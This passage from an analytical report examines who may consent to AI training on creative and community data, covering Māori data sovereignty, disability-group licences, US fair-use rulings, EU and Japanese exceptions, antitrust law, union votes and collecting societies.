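Indigenous peoples already make collective decisions about the use of their data. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that a people should govern its own data, including its language and traditional knowledge, under its own customs. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports this principle by recognising their right to control their cultural heritage.

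The CARE principles, a widely used statement of the idea, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, data should benefit the people it comes from, and they should control it. Whoever uses the data must account for how that use supports those people, whose rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage. Garrido-Merchán describes the principles as a claim to collective as well as individual control. The principles include no means of enforcement.

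Te Hiku Media, a radio station and technology charity in the far north of New Zealand that belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes), has built a working system around similar ideas. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, written under the station's full name, Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, describes how its archive grew. Presenters interviewed elders who were native speakers, and staff recorded community meetings on tape and later on video. The station digitised thousands of hours of this audio. Transcribing it by hand was slow, so in 2018 the station began teaching computers Māori, which led to a speech recognition tool called Kaituhi. The station credits its success in gathering language data to the trust it had built with Māori communities.

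The station's mandate comes from its tribal ownership and from a meeting on 30 May 2013, when elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that set its digital direction. They also confirmed its purpose of passing on the Māori spoken in the region. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It doesn't seem to put individual requests to a vote of the five iwi, so in practice its staff apply the purpose that the elders approved.

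The station Te Hiku Media has turned guardianship, or *kaitiakitanga*, into a licence. Under the version for Kaituhi, people who upload recordings keep guardianship of them, and nobody may use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. The station also gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and from people committed to helping them revive their languages, according to its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022).

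After Te Hiku built its speech recognition engine, it also turned down big technology companies that tried to buy the rights to its language data, according to Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, said the companies wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service".

Other uses are allowed on conditions. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), published conditions for access to recordings in a release about work involving Te Hiku. They bar profit from the access and any reuse the parties have not agreed to. They also require a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use. These terms are more specific than those of most commercial training licences.

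*A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that Te Hiku bought its own computer, at half price, to train language models. The community could therefore refuse, and keep control of its recordings, without giving up speech technology.

Te Hiku's refusal kept an unusually good archive out of commercial hands, but the licence can't stop a developer that gets Māori text or speech elsewhere. According to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all write Māori fluently because developers scraped text and audio that Māori communities and academics had produced. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, treats this fluency as a critical loss of sovereignty over the language. Jones told Context, a news site, that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organisation release a speech model.

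### Licences written by disability groups

Communities without tribal institutions can write licences too. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three advocacy organisations for people with dwarfism or visual impairments. Image generators often portray disabled people badly, so each organisation had collected 400 annotated photos showing how its members wanted to appear. Each received funding for its time and agreed to release its photos openly. Three of the five researchers work at Microsoft Research.

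The researchers interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes, then held a 90-minute class on copyright and data licences. In an hour-long session, each lead built a licence by choosing one of two standard Creative Commons licences as a base and adding rules on credit, permitted uses, banned uses and community values. All three leads chose the base that requires users to credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms, rather than the one that would have given up control entirely.

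Their additions differed a good deal. A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments allowed AI training and accessibility research but banned altering the photos, partly because people had turned earlier images of disabled people into memes. An organisation for people with dwarfism banned use by the media, by for-profit companies and in entertainment such as wrestling and circuses. It also banned use by drug companies and in medical research, because it rejects the idea that its members need changing. The third organisation was open to use in most settings, possibly including commercial ones, but not for surveillance, discriminatory profiling or attempts to identify the people shown.

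The leads said the process helped them understand their choices, but they doubted that anyone would obey the resulting terms. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions" and whether the organisation or the website hosting the photos would check compliance. The study didn't follow the licences into use, so it doesn't show whether anyone checked or complied. The terms may also conflict. The base licence normally allows alteration and commercial use, and a company accused of breaking an added ban could cite that permission.

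### Dissenters inside a community

The project leads made the final decisions, and members didn't vote on the licences. Choksi and colleagues recommend broader community deliberation in future. They also found that members can disagree badly. When the dwarfism organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, members complained, some ended up on probation, and the organisation cut ties with a company whose products it had sold. The organisation's licence states on behalf of people with dwarfism that "we do not wish to be altered or changed", though some of them may well want medical research.

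Members of another organisation usually agreed, in large WhatsApp groups, to share their data. The researchers interpret this as a sign of trust, but refusing is harder in front of everyone than in private.

The best reply is that these decisions cover only what the group has collected, so individuals can still consent for themselves. A member who wants a drug company to have her photos can send it other photos, and a Māori speaker can record her voice for any company she likes.

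That reply is weaker when a community claims the language itself. Māori is legally a taonga, or treasure, that belongs to the Māori people, as Kukutai (2024) explains. On that view, a speaker who sells a company hundreds of hours of recordings is selling something that belongs partly to others. She could answer that it is her own voice, and that nobody asked her before the elders met. Defenders of community control would reply that a developer can nearly always find one willing person, so if that person's agreement were enough, almost no community could refuse. They can also point out that many speakers in an old archive are dead, so somebody has to decide for them, and their descendants have a better claim to do so than a technology company.

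## The case against requiring permission, individual or collective

People have always read novels to learn how to write rival ones, and nobody expects them to ask first. Developers who train without permission argue that training is the same kind of learning. On this view, anyone may learn from a novel, a news article or a language without an author's or a community's permission. So a union or collecting society can't refuse on an author's behalf something that she couldn't refuse herself.

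There is also an economic argument against permission. Even if authors have something to sell, making developers buy it could protect the richest companies, pay most people almost nothing and let sellers fix prices.

### Training as learning in Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison between training and reading in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. American courts weigh four factors to decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. Alsup found that the books' expressive nature counted against Anthropic, but that the other three factors favoured training.

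Fair use depends partly on whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Alsup thought Anthropic's copying of books was clearly transformative because the company used them to build a model that writes new text. Readers pay for a book once, and he called it "unthinkable" to charge them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

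Anthropic copied whole books, but Alsup thought this reasonable because a model needs billions of words and the public never saw the copies. He assumed in the authors' favour that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. This didn't change his conclusion because Anthropic's software filtered the output and the authors didn't allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing passage. He said they could bring a different case if it ever did.

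The authors also argued that models would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition.

Alsup ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to keep pirated books in a permanent library. He sent those claims to trial, and Anthropic then settled them. His order also contains some evidence against the common claim that licensing is impractical. Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book scanning, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars buying print books, often second-hand, and scanned them. This is better evidence that licensing was the more expensive option than that it was impossible.

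### Market harm in Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later another Northern District of California judge, Vince Chhabria, also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). But he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission will be illegal in most cases.

Thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is transformative, but thought the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He was concerned about market dilution, in which AI-written books take sales from human-written ones without copying them. He expected this effect to vary by type of book. A lesser-known biography of Lyndon Johnson or a typical spy novel might lose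 many sales, while a memoir might not, because people read memoirs for the person who wrote them.

Meta won because the authors barely raised this argument and offered no evidence for it. Chhabria added that plaintiffs "will often win" if they bring better evidence about the market, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*. That evidence could be hard to find. According to the Mass Law Blog, plaintiffs would have to show that the model at issue can write full-length works in their genre, that those works reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the plaintiffs' books. In this case, Meta had produced data showing no effect on the authors' sales.

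The ruling binds only the thirteen authors. For everyone else, the two decisions leave the "learning" argument unsettled. The judges, who sit on the same court, agreed that training is a new kind of use but disagreed about whether competition from the models' output matters.

### The first appeal ruling went against the developer

On 29 September 2026, an American appeal court ruled on AI training for the first time. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, treated the dispute as "an ordinary copyright case" and found that the training was not fair use.

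Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors summarise the points of law in each judgment in short headnotes. ROSS was a start-up building a rival search tool. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the courts found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 of those headnotes.

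ROSS's tool showed users only passages from judgments, which nobody owns, and not the headnotes. Judge Alsup had relied heavily on the absence of infringing output in Anthropic's case. ROSS lost anyway, because it wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. It advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

How far this ruling reaches is disputed. ROSS's AI didn't generate text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this. But in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, an American lobby group for rightsholders, Madigan (2026) reads the ruling as a warning to chatbot developers as well. The ruling probably threatens specialised products most. A tool trained on one newspaper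 to write rival news reports closely resembles ROSS, whereas the developer of a general chatbot can say that its product does many things no newspaper does.

### Whether lost licence fees count as harm

Both California judges refused to count the training fees that authors had lost, reasoning that doing so would be circular. Every unlicensed use costs the owner a fee she could have charged for it, so if lost fees counted, no use would ever be fair. A court must first decide whether she has a right to charge.

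The U.S. Copyright Office disagreed in its 2025 report on training, arguing that unlicensed copying should weigh against a developer where licences are available or likely to become available. In the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.*, Judge Stephanos Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for training data. He admits in the ruling that he had changed his mind about the case since 2023.

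This disagreement matters greatly to collecting societies, because the lost fees are the ones they want to collect. If the Copyright Office is right, a society's licence has legal value even before many developers buy it, since its existence is evidence of a market. The $3.2 billion in known AI licensing revenue since 2023 would also gradually weaken the fair use defence. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, also for the Copyright Alliance, counts more than 100 lawsuits, most of which depend on fair use. Developers can reply that companies often pay for fresh data, convenient access or freedom from lawsuits, and that paying for those things doesn't amount to admitting that training needs a licence.

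The Copyright Office thought that training for non-commercial research would often be fair use, but that commercial training on vast numbers of works, especially pirated copies, to produce competing content would not be. It preferred to let the voluntary licensing market develop before the government intervened.

### Exceptions in Europe and Japan

Some legislatures have passed text and data mining exceptions, which let people copy works for computational analysis without permission. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two. Article 3 lets universities, libraries and similar bodies copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rightsholders can't opt out. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, but excludes works whose owners have opted out. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting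 these opt-outs.

A group can make an Article 4 reservation. In October 2023 SACEM, the French music society, announced that it was opting out on behalf of its members. But such a notice may not count as machine-readable, which the directive expects for works online.

Rightsholders have long argued that Article 4 was never meant for generative AI. The first case on this question to reach the EU's highest court may settle it. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complained that Google had trained the Gemini models on its articles and reproduced them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. In an opinion on *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* delivered on 3 November 2026, the court's adviser treats training as copying but finds no conflict between the exception and the "three-step test", which requires that an exception cover a special case, not interfere with the normal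 sale of the work and not unreasonably harm the owner (Szpunar, 2026). If the court agreed, developers could train in Europe on works they can lawfully access unless the owners had objected.

Szpunar mainly advised the court not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concluded that a chatbot that fetches and reuses news articles to answer questions can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. The judges don't have to follow his opinion.

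Japan goes further than the EU. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose isn't for someone to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The law lists data analysis as an example. There is no opt-out, so a developer can train on a Japanese novelist's books even if she objects. The exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The exception also doesn't cover training meant to make a model reproduce a particular work's expression, because the model's users would then be enjoying that expression.

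### Australia's planned law

In October 2025 Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception for text and data mining and asked an expert group to consider paid collective licensing instead. A year later the government had announced legislation that would let AI companies build models on authors' work without a licence, according to the Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026). The Guild is collecting signatures against the plan, which would apply to authors from any country.

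The law would be a problem for people who have already refused elsewhere. Daniel Kibblesmith kept his picture book out of the HarperCollins deal, but if the law passes as the Guild describes it, a company training in Australia might not need his permission. It would also override the wishes of the large majority of Australian authors in the 2024 survey who wouldn't allow training on their existing work.

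A supporter could rightly say that a parliament is the most legitimate collective body, since everyone votes for it. But authors are a tiny share of the voters, and most of the rest gain from cheap AI. Foreign authors have no vote. A copyright exception also wouldn't permit the use of personal data or of someone's voice.

### What licences would cost

Suppose a new developer needs 200,000 books. That is a modest number, since Alsup accepted that even a model trained mostly on other text would need hundreds of thousands. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, they would cost $1 billion. If buying and scanning a second-hand copy costs $10 (an assumption), they would cost $2 million. A university laboratory might be able to raise $2 million, but not $1 billion. Meta's lowest forecast of its generative AI revenue over ten years is $460 billion, and $1 billion is about 0.2% of that. Requiring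 permission might therefore leave only the largest companies able to train models.

Requiring permission can also protect the owner's products from competition. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, and used its headnotes to train its own AI search function. ROSS closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit between the two companies, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), an American digital rights group, joined library associations and the Internet Archive in filing a brief supporting ROSS. A collective body with an exclusive mandate would be more dangerous, since it could shut a newcomer out of a whole field of writing.

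These worries are serious objections to badly designed permission, but weaker ones to permission in general. A society can charge a share of revenue, as the licence Yahoo bought does, so that a start-up with no income owes almost nothing. Free training doesn't put small developers on equal terms either, because the richest companies also have the most computers to train on. The worst outcome for a start-up is probably that courts require licences while no society sells them, because only the largest companies can afford to negotiate publisher by publisher. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but turned to a pirate library after finding that authors usually held the rights, that no organisation licensed those rights collectively, and that some publishers didn't reply.

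Chhabria called the idea that rulings against developers would stop AI development "ridiculous". If the works are as necessary as developers claim, he wrote, the developers will find a way to pay for them. He also noted that a developer that loses a fair use case often buys a licence rather than shutting down.

### Payments of a few dollars

Suppose a law required developers to share 10% of their revenue, and a developer earned $3 billion, the top of Meta's forecast for 2025. The pool would be $300 million. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, and paid by length, a novel of 130,000 tokens would earn its author $2.60 a year. Someone with 20,000 tokens of forum posts would get 40 cents, which might be less than the cost of sending the payment.

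The figure for the novel depends heavily on paying for every word equally, but one Meta employee wrote that the best training resources were "definitely books". HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 each, nearly a thousand times that figure. So the argument works well for forum posts but badly for books. The $300 million would also be a significant sum if a group spent it together. It would pay 3,000 journalists $100,000 each, but only if the people who wrote the posts and novels agreed to give up their few dollars, or if someone decided for them.

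### Why freelancers can't set a price together

When unions and societies raise the price of training data, they act like cartels. One novel is about as useful to a developer as another, so competition between authors would push the price close to zero. If authors agree on a minimum price, the developer pays more, and its customers may too.

American law treats collective bargaining differently depending on who is selling. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, competitors may not agree on prices, even reasonable ones. Individuals who do so can go to prison for up to ten years, and buyers can sue for three times their losses. The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labour is not a commodity, and together with later laws it exempts employees' unions, which is why Hollywood's screenwriters could strike over AI in 2023. But if 5,000 freelance illustrators agreed not to license their work for training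 for less than $50 an image, they would be fixing prices. If they all refused to deal until a developer paid, that would be an illegal boycott.

A good cause doesn't exempt a group from competition law. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who mostly defended poor people for fees set by the city, stopped taking cases until the city paid them more. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had broken competition law.

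Freelancers have some options under US antitrust law. In 2022 an appeal court ruled that Puerto Rican jockeys could jointly refuse to race, even though they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about pay for their labour. That reasoning might cover voice actors who record for a speech model, but probably not a novelist licensing a book she finished ten years ago, because she is selling rights in an existing product. Freelancers can also publish advice and template contracts, lobby for new laws, and individually decide to refuse.

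### The decrees on American music societies

Collecting societies can sell a joint licence because courts judge them more leniently. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat the blanket licences of ASCAP and BMI, the two largest American music societies, as automatically illegal price-fixing. No songwriter could sell a licence for millions of songs alone, and the members stayed free to deal directly with broadcasters.

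This tolerance comes with close supervision. The government sued the two societies for anti-competitive conduct, and since 1941 both have operated under court-enforced settlements called consent decrees. They may hold only non-exclusive rights from their members, must license anyone who applies and must treat similar customers alike. If a society and a customer can't agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets one.

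ASCAP can argue about price but can't refuse a radio station. When large music publishers tried to withdraw their songs only from digital services such as Pandora, the courts held that ASCAP still had to license the songs to Pandora unless the publishers withdrew them entirely. An AI society under similar rules would have to license even developers its members strongly objected to, which is close to a statutory licence. ASCAP can't enter this market without a change to its consent decree, which lets it license only public performances, not the copying involved in training.

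American societies that want to keep the power to refuse therefore have to stay small enough, or leave their members free enough, to avoid such treatment.

### Europe's guidelines for the self-employed

EU competition law also counts a self-employed person as a business, so joint fees are normally illegal. In 2022 the European Commission published guidelines that relax this for solo self-employed people, meaning those who have no employees and rely mainly on their own labour. The competition rules don't apply to their collective agreements on working conditions if they:

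- earn at least half of their work income from one client,
- work side by side with that client's employees, or
- work through a digital labour platform.

The Commission also promised not to act against others who bargain with a much stronger company, such as one with a turnover above €2 million or at least ten staff. Twenty German translators could therefore bargain collectively with a publisher that employs fifty people and insist on a clause against AI training in their contracts, while American freelancers who did the same would risk a lawsuit.

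The European Commission's guidelines on collective agreements by solo self-employed people apply more clearly to work than to data. They cover services and exclude people who merely exploit an asset, which might describe a photographer licensing old pictures. The Commission separately promises not to act against authors and performers who bargain jointly for fair pay under the copyright directive, and that pay may include fees for existing works, but the promise doesn't bind national courts. The guidelines don't cover forum users, because they aren't selling their labour.

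### Proposals for a safe harbour

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want to change competition law so that creators can bargain together. They start from the same fact as the cartel argument, that competition pushes the price of information towards zero, but draw the opposite conclusion. Writing an article costs money even though copying it is free, so at a price of zero people stop writing. Copyright already suspends competition to prevent this. AI makes it easier to extract value from information that copyright doesn't protect, and most of the gain would go to the few companies big enough to exploit that information.

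They ask competition authorities to issue guidance or a "safe harbour", a rule that conduct within certain limits is legal, for joint ventures that strengthen information producers. A narrower American bill, the Protect Working Musicians Act of 2023, which Congress didn't pass, would have let small independent musicians negotiate together with streaming platforms and AI developers. The risk is that large publishers, which already have the power to negotiate alone, would use a safe harbour too. A size limit like the one in that bill would remove much of this risk.

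Vincent and colleagues also suggest that American states could help through Parker immunity. This doctrine, which dates from a 1943 case, exempts restraints on competition from federal competition law if a state has clearly chosen them and actively supervises them. A state could in theory approve the fees of an authors' coalition. But copyright is federal law, and a court might find that it overrides a state scheme for licensing books.

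Any safe harbour would only make it legal for authors to name a price together. A developer whose training counts as fair use could still decline to pay it.

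## Who may speak for whom

Even if competition law let authors bargain together, it would not settle whether their group may bind an author who disagrees or never voted. The strictest view is that it never may. Defenders of collective consent think it sometimes may, but for different reasons. Unions rely on majority votes, data trusts on the trustee's duty of loyalty, and extended licences on non-members' right to opt out. Each reason addresses one of three questions: whether the people bound by a group chose it, whether it must be loyal to them, and whether they can leave.

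### What the ratification votes show

Screenwriters ratified their 2026 contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The guild has more than 11,000 members, according to Screen Daily, so at most 43% voted. In 2023, after the strike, about 9,000 voted and 99% approved that year's contract, according to WHYY's *Writers union votes to ratify contract, ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that the actors' 2026 contract won 91.42% of the vote, but that only 19.25% of members returned a ballot.

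About 18% of eligible actors voted for the successor to the 2023 contract, under 2% voted against it and 81% did not vote. The 2023 contract won a smaller share of the votes cast, 78%, but turnout was higher, at just over 38% according to Dalton (2023) in *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over*. About 30% of eligible members therefore voted for the 2023 contract.

Low turnout is poor evidence that the silent members opposed the deal. If everyone had voted, about 60% of the actors who abstained would have had to vote no to defeat it. Among the writers, the figure is roughly four in five. Fewer than one in ten voters opposed either contract, and it's hard to believe that the abstainers differed from them so much. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) described the actors' result as widely expected after calm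 talks, so contented members had little reason to vote. Anger does give members a reason to vote, and in 2023, when AI was the main cause of dissent, turnout was twice as high.

The votes are equally poor evidence that members approved of the training terms. Members could only vote yes or no on a whole package covering pay, pensions, health and AI. The guild's announcement of the writers' result lists gains in the contract, including health money, streaming payments and a new minimum for rewriting a script from page one, but not the clause on training licences. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, guessed in 2023 that 99% of members would have ratified his union's contract if not for AI. If he was right, about a fifth of voters rejected the deal because of AI. Others may have disliked the AI terms and voted yes for the money.

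The people who can vote on the contract also aren't the same as the people it binds. In 2023 all 145,000 SAG-AFTRA members could vote, although only about 60,000 worked under the film and television contract. A radio presenter could vote on film actors' terms, while non-members who worked under the contract could not vote at all.

### The majority rule and its limits

Under the National Labor Relations Act, a union chosen by a majority of employees has legal authority to bargain for everyone in the bargaining unit, the group of jobs it represents. The act doesn't require a vote on each contract. Unions hold ratification votes because their own rules call for them. A union keeps its authority until the workers vote it out, so probably very few working screenwriters have ever voted on whether the Writers Guild should represent them.

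In return for this power over people who never joined, the courts have imposed a duty of fair representation on unions. The duty began with a 1944 Supreme Court case about a union of white railway firemen that excluded Black firemen from membership and then negotiated a contract to push them out of their jobs. The court held that a union with power to bind all the firemen had to represent all of them without hostile discrimination.

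Since 1967, a US union has breached its duty of fair representation if it treats someone it represents in a way that is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. In 1991 the Supreme Court applied this test to a case in which pilots at Continental Airlines argued that their union had ended a strike on terms worse than simply giving up. The court held that a poor deal breaches the duty only if it is so unreasonable as to be irrational.

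A screenwriter who sued the guild over the training clause would almost certainly lose under that test. The guild got notice and a meeting without giving up anything obvious, which is a modest result but hardly an irrational one. She would have a much better case if the guild won a share of the money from a training licence and paid it only to its members, not to the other writers covered by the contract.

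The duty of fair representation also covers only the bargaining unit. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that retired workers aren't part of it, so a union generally owes them no such duty. This matters more for AI than for wages, because a pay rise concerns people who will work under the contract, while a studio that licenses its library for AI training is licensing scripts by people who retired years ago. Those writers may have no vote and no claim against the guild.

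An American writer who resigns from the union can keep a covered job, but she loses her vote and the contract still binds her. In California and New York, she may also still have to pay the union a fee. To escape the contract's terms, she would have to write only for companies that haven't signed it.

On balance, the majority rule seems well suited to terms of employment, such as the ban on treating a chatbot's draft as a writer's work, because those terms apply to everyone on the job and the workers can renegotiate them. It is a weaker basis for permission to train on finished work. The Hollywood guilds can reply that they haven't given such permission. A writer who had already signed her copyright over to the studio lost nothing when the guild won only a meeting. The advertising contracts are harder to defend on this ground because they let SAG-AFTRA alone agree to training on a performance,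 even if the performer objects.

### The health plan and the training clause

The writers' 2026 contract combined a weak clause on AI training with more money for their health plan. The plan lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). The Writers Guild of America projects that the plan will receive at least $321 million extra over four years. The companies will provide $280 million of this in new money, and the other $41 million will come from the guild's parental leave fund, through a one-off transfer of $25 million and a small shift in contributions.

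RedShark News' *No more strikes?* concluded that "it seems" writers traded AI enforcement for the health money. Neither side seems to have confirmed such a trade. Both terms are in the same contract, and the guild called the health fund a key focus of the talks. Studio insiders quoted in TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks* said the studios opened with a "significant and meaningful" increase in health contributions. People close to the talks said instead that the contract has no training fee because no studio was about to sign a licensing partnership.

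There can be a trade-off without an explicit swap, though, because a union has only so much pressure to apply, and any it uses on health isn't available for AI. If the guild did choose between the two, it probably chose well for most members. At the 1.2% rate that writers get on some foreign sales, studios would have to earn about $23 billion from training licences before the writers' share matched $280 million. That is roughly seven times all known revenue from licensing data for AI since 2023.

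The conflict of interest is between groups of writers. From July 2027 a writer must earn $53,773 a year to qualify for health cover, up from $46,759 in the year starting July 2025. Someone who earns $50,000 will lose her cover unless she has enough credit from better years. She has no more say over training than a successful showrunner, and she benefits less from what the guild won instead. A writer who has left the business has no say and does not share in those gains.

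The four-year term raises a similar problem, because the members who voted in April 2026 also decided for people who will start writing for television in 2028 and won't be able to strike over AI before 2030. Any contract binds some newcomers, but AI could change a lot in four years. The studios had pushed for five years, according to Screen Daily, and RedShark News reported that a longer period of labour peace was their top priority in every contract this year. The argument for the four-year term is that it locks in the companies' health payments for the same four years.

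### Publishers and authors in one society

A union at least keeps employers out of its membership, but collecting societies for text often represent authors and publishers together, as Kopinor does in Norway. Authors and publishers agree that AI companies should pay, but they can disagree about much else. A publisher might want to license translated novels for training and also save money by using the resulting translation software. Its translators would probably want to refuse the license.

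They also disagree about who gets the money, because licence fees go to whoever holds the rights. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a paper that considers levies on AI and payment rights that authors would keep even after signing away their copyright.

In Germany, such a conflict went unchecked for decades. VG Wort, the country's society for texts, paid publishers a fixed share, up to half, of money that the law gave to authors. A single member, the copyright scholar Martin Vogel, sued the society. After years of litigation, Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2016 that VG Wort had no right to make those payments, and many publishers had to pay money back. Parliament partly reversed the result in 2021 by giving publishers a share again, normally no more than a third.

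Performers face the same problem with record labels. Sanganee (2026), in *Nordisk kunstnerfront*, reports that in June 2026 musicians' and performers' organisations from across the Nordic countries objected that labels were signing AI deals with technology companies behind closed doors, and demanded collective agreements on AI. Owning a recording doesn't make a label the performers' representative, and the performers' organisations want that role.

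### What EU law requires of a collecting society

The EU wrote rules for these conflicts in 2014, in its directive on collective rights management. Member states apply it through their own laws. Finland's act came into force on 1 January 2017, according to Ekqvist, Oesch and colleagues (2023), in *The legal regime applicable to collecting societies (CSs)*. The directive contains these duties:

- A society must act in the best interests of the rightsholders it represents.
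- Rightsholders must consent specifically to each right, category of rights or type of work that the society manages for them, and the society must have a record of it.
- They can withdraw that authority with no more than six months' notice.
- Different categories of members, such as authors and publishers, must have fair and balanced representation in the society's decisions.
- Managers must declare their conflicts of interest every year.
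- Societies and their customers must negotiate licences in good faith, and the price must be reasonable for the value of the use.

The second duty affects old mandates. Suppose a novelist signed a form in 1998 that let her society license "photocopying and similar reproduction". Training involves copying her novel, but few people would call it similar to photocopying. If the form covered "all reproduction, including digital", the society would have a much better legal argument, though she still wouldn't have had AI in mind when she signed. The society's safest course is to ask her again. The withdrawal right helps her less than it seems to, because a developer could easily copy her novel and train on it within six months.

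Among the Nordic societies, STIM asked its members for a new mandate for AI, while Kopinor relies on mandates it already had. Denmark's culture ministry went further and approved the country's first extended licence for data mining and AI on 8 December 2025, according to Foged (2026) in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*.

In *Licensing works for AI*, published in the legal journal Lov & Data in September 2026, the Finnish government lawyer Viveca Still tests the Nordic societies' practice against the 2014 directive and the 2019 copyright directive. The study's main concern is whether the societies are selling permission that nobody needs. The reach of the EU's exceptions for text and data mining is uncertain, especially for generative AI. But Still considers it clear that an AI company needs permission to include protected material in its output, and that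 it doesn't need permission for a use that an exception clearly covers. The societies extend their licences to such exempt uses too. Still asks whether that practice fits the directive's licensing rules, which the study reads as a duty to license responsibly.

Suppose a university pays a society €50,000 for an AI licence, and €30,000 of that is for research copying that the law already allows. Authors cannot refuse or charge for that copying, so they cannot give the society a mandate to sell it. The society's members would gain at the university's expense. The society could answer that nobody knows exactly where the copyright exceptions end, and that customers want one licence that covers everything. That is a fair answer if the price reflects only the uses that need permission. In Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI*, the Nordic music societies list text and data mining among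 the activities that need a licence, but add "if and to the extent it applies".

Danish law deals with the overlap more directly. Its extended licences can fill gaps in the exceptions but not replace them, according to IRIS, a newsletter on media law. As with Spain's draft decree, though, these gaps consist largely of works whose owners have reserved their rights. Foged reports that many Danish rightsholders did so on their organisations' advice. A novelist outside the society who has already reserved her rights might have to object again to stay out of the licence, unless her reservation counts as an objection.

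### How each arrangement answers the three questions

| Arrangement | Did the people it binds choose it? | What loyalty does it owe them? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract (US) | By majority, often long ago, though members elect the leaders | No arbitrary, discriminatory or bad-faith treatment | Only by avoiding covered work |
| Voluntary collecting society (EU) | Yes, though perhaps before AI licences existed | It must act in their best interests | Yes, with up to six months' notice |
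| Extended licence | Members did, outsiders didn't | Outsiders get the same terms as members | Yes, if they hear about it |
| Statutory licence | Only by electing a parliament | Payment of the royalty | No |
| Class settlement | No, a court appoints the representatives | A judge checks that they represent the class adequately | Yes, until a deadline |
| Data trust | Yes | Undivided loyalty, which a court can enforce | Yes, by moving to another trust |
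| Data cooperative | Yes, and members vote | It must act in members' interests | Yes, by resigning |
| Community decision, as at Te Hiku Media | Through tribal ownership and a meeting of elders | Guardianship under custom | Partly, since a speaker can make new recordings elsewhere |
| Citizens' assembly | No, organisers draw it by lottery | Fair consideration of the evidence | Only if the rules allow opting out |

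The data trust is the strongest arrangement in theory, but no trust is known to have licensed anyone's data for training a general model. The union does poorly on letting members leave and modestly on loyalty to them, but it has regular elections, a contract that members can read and a vote on each renewal. No other arrangement in the table has used these safeguards on this scale for AI.

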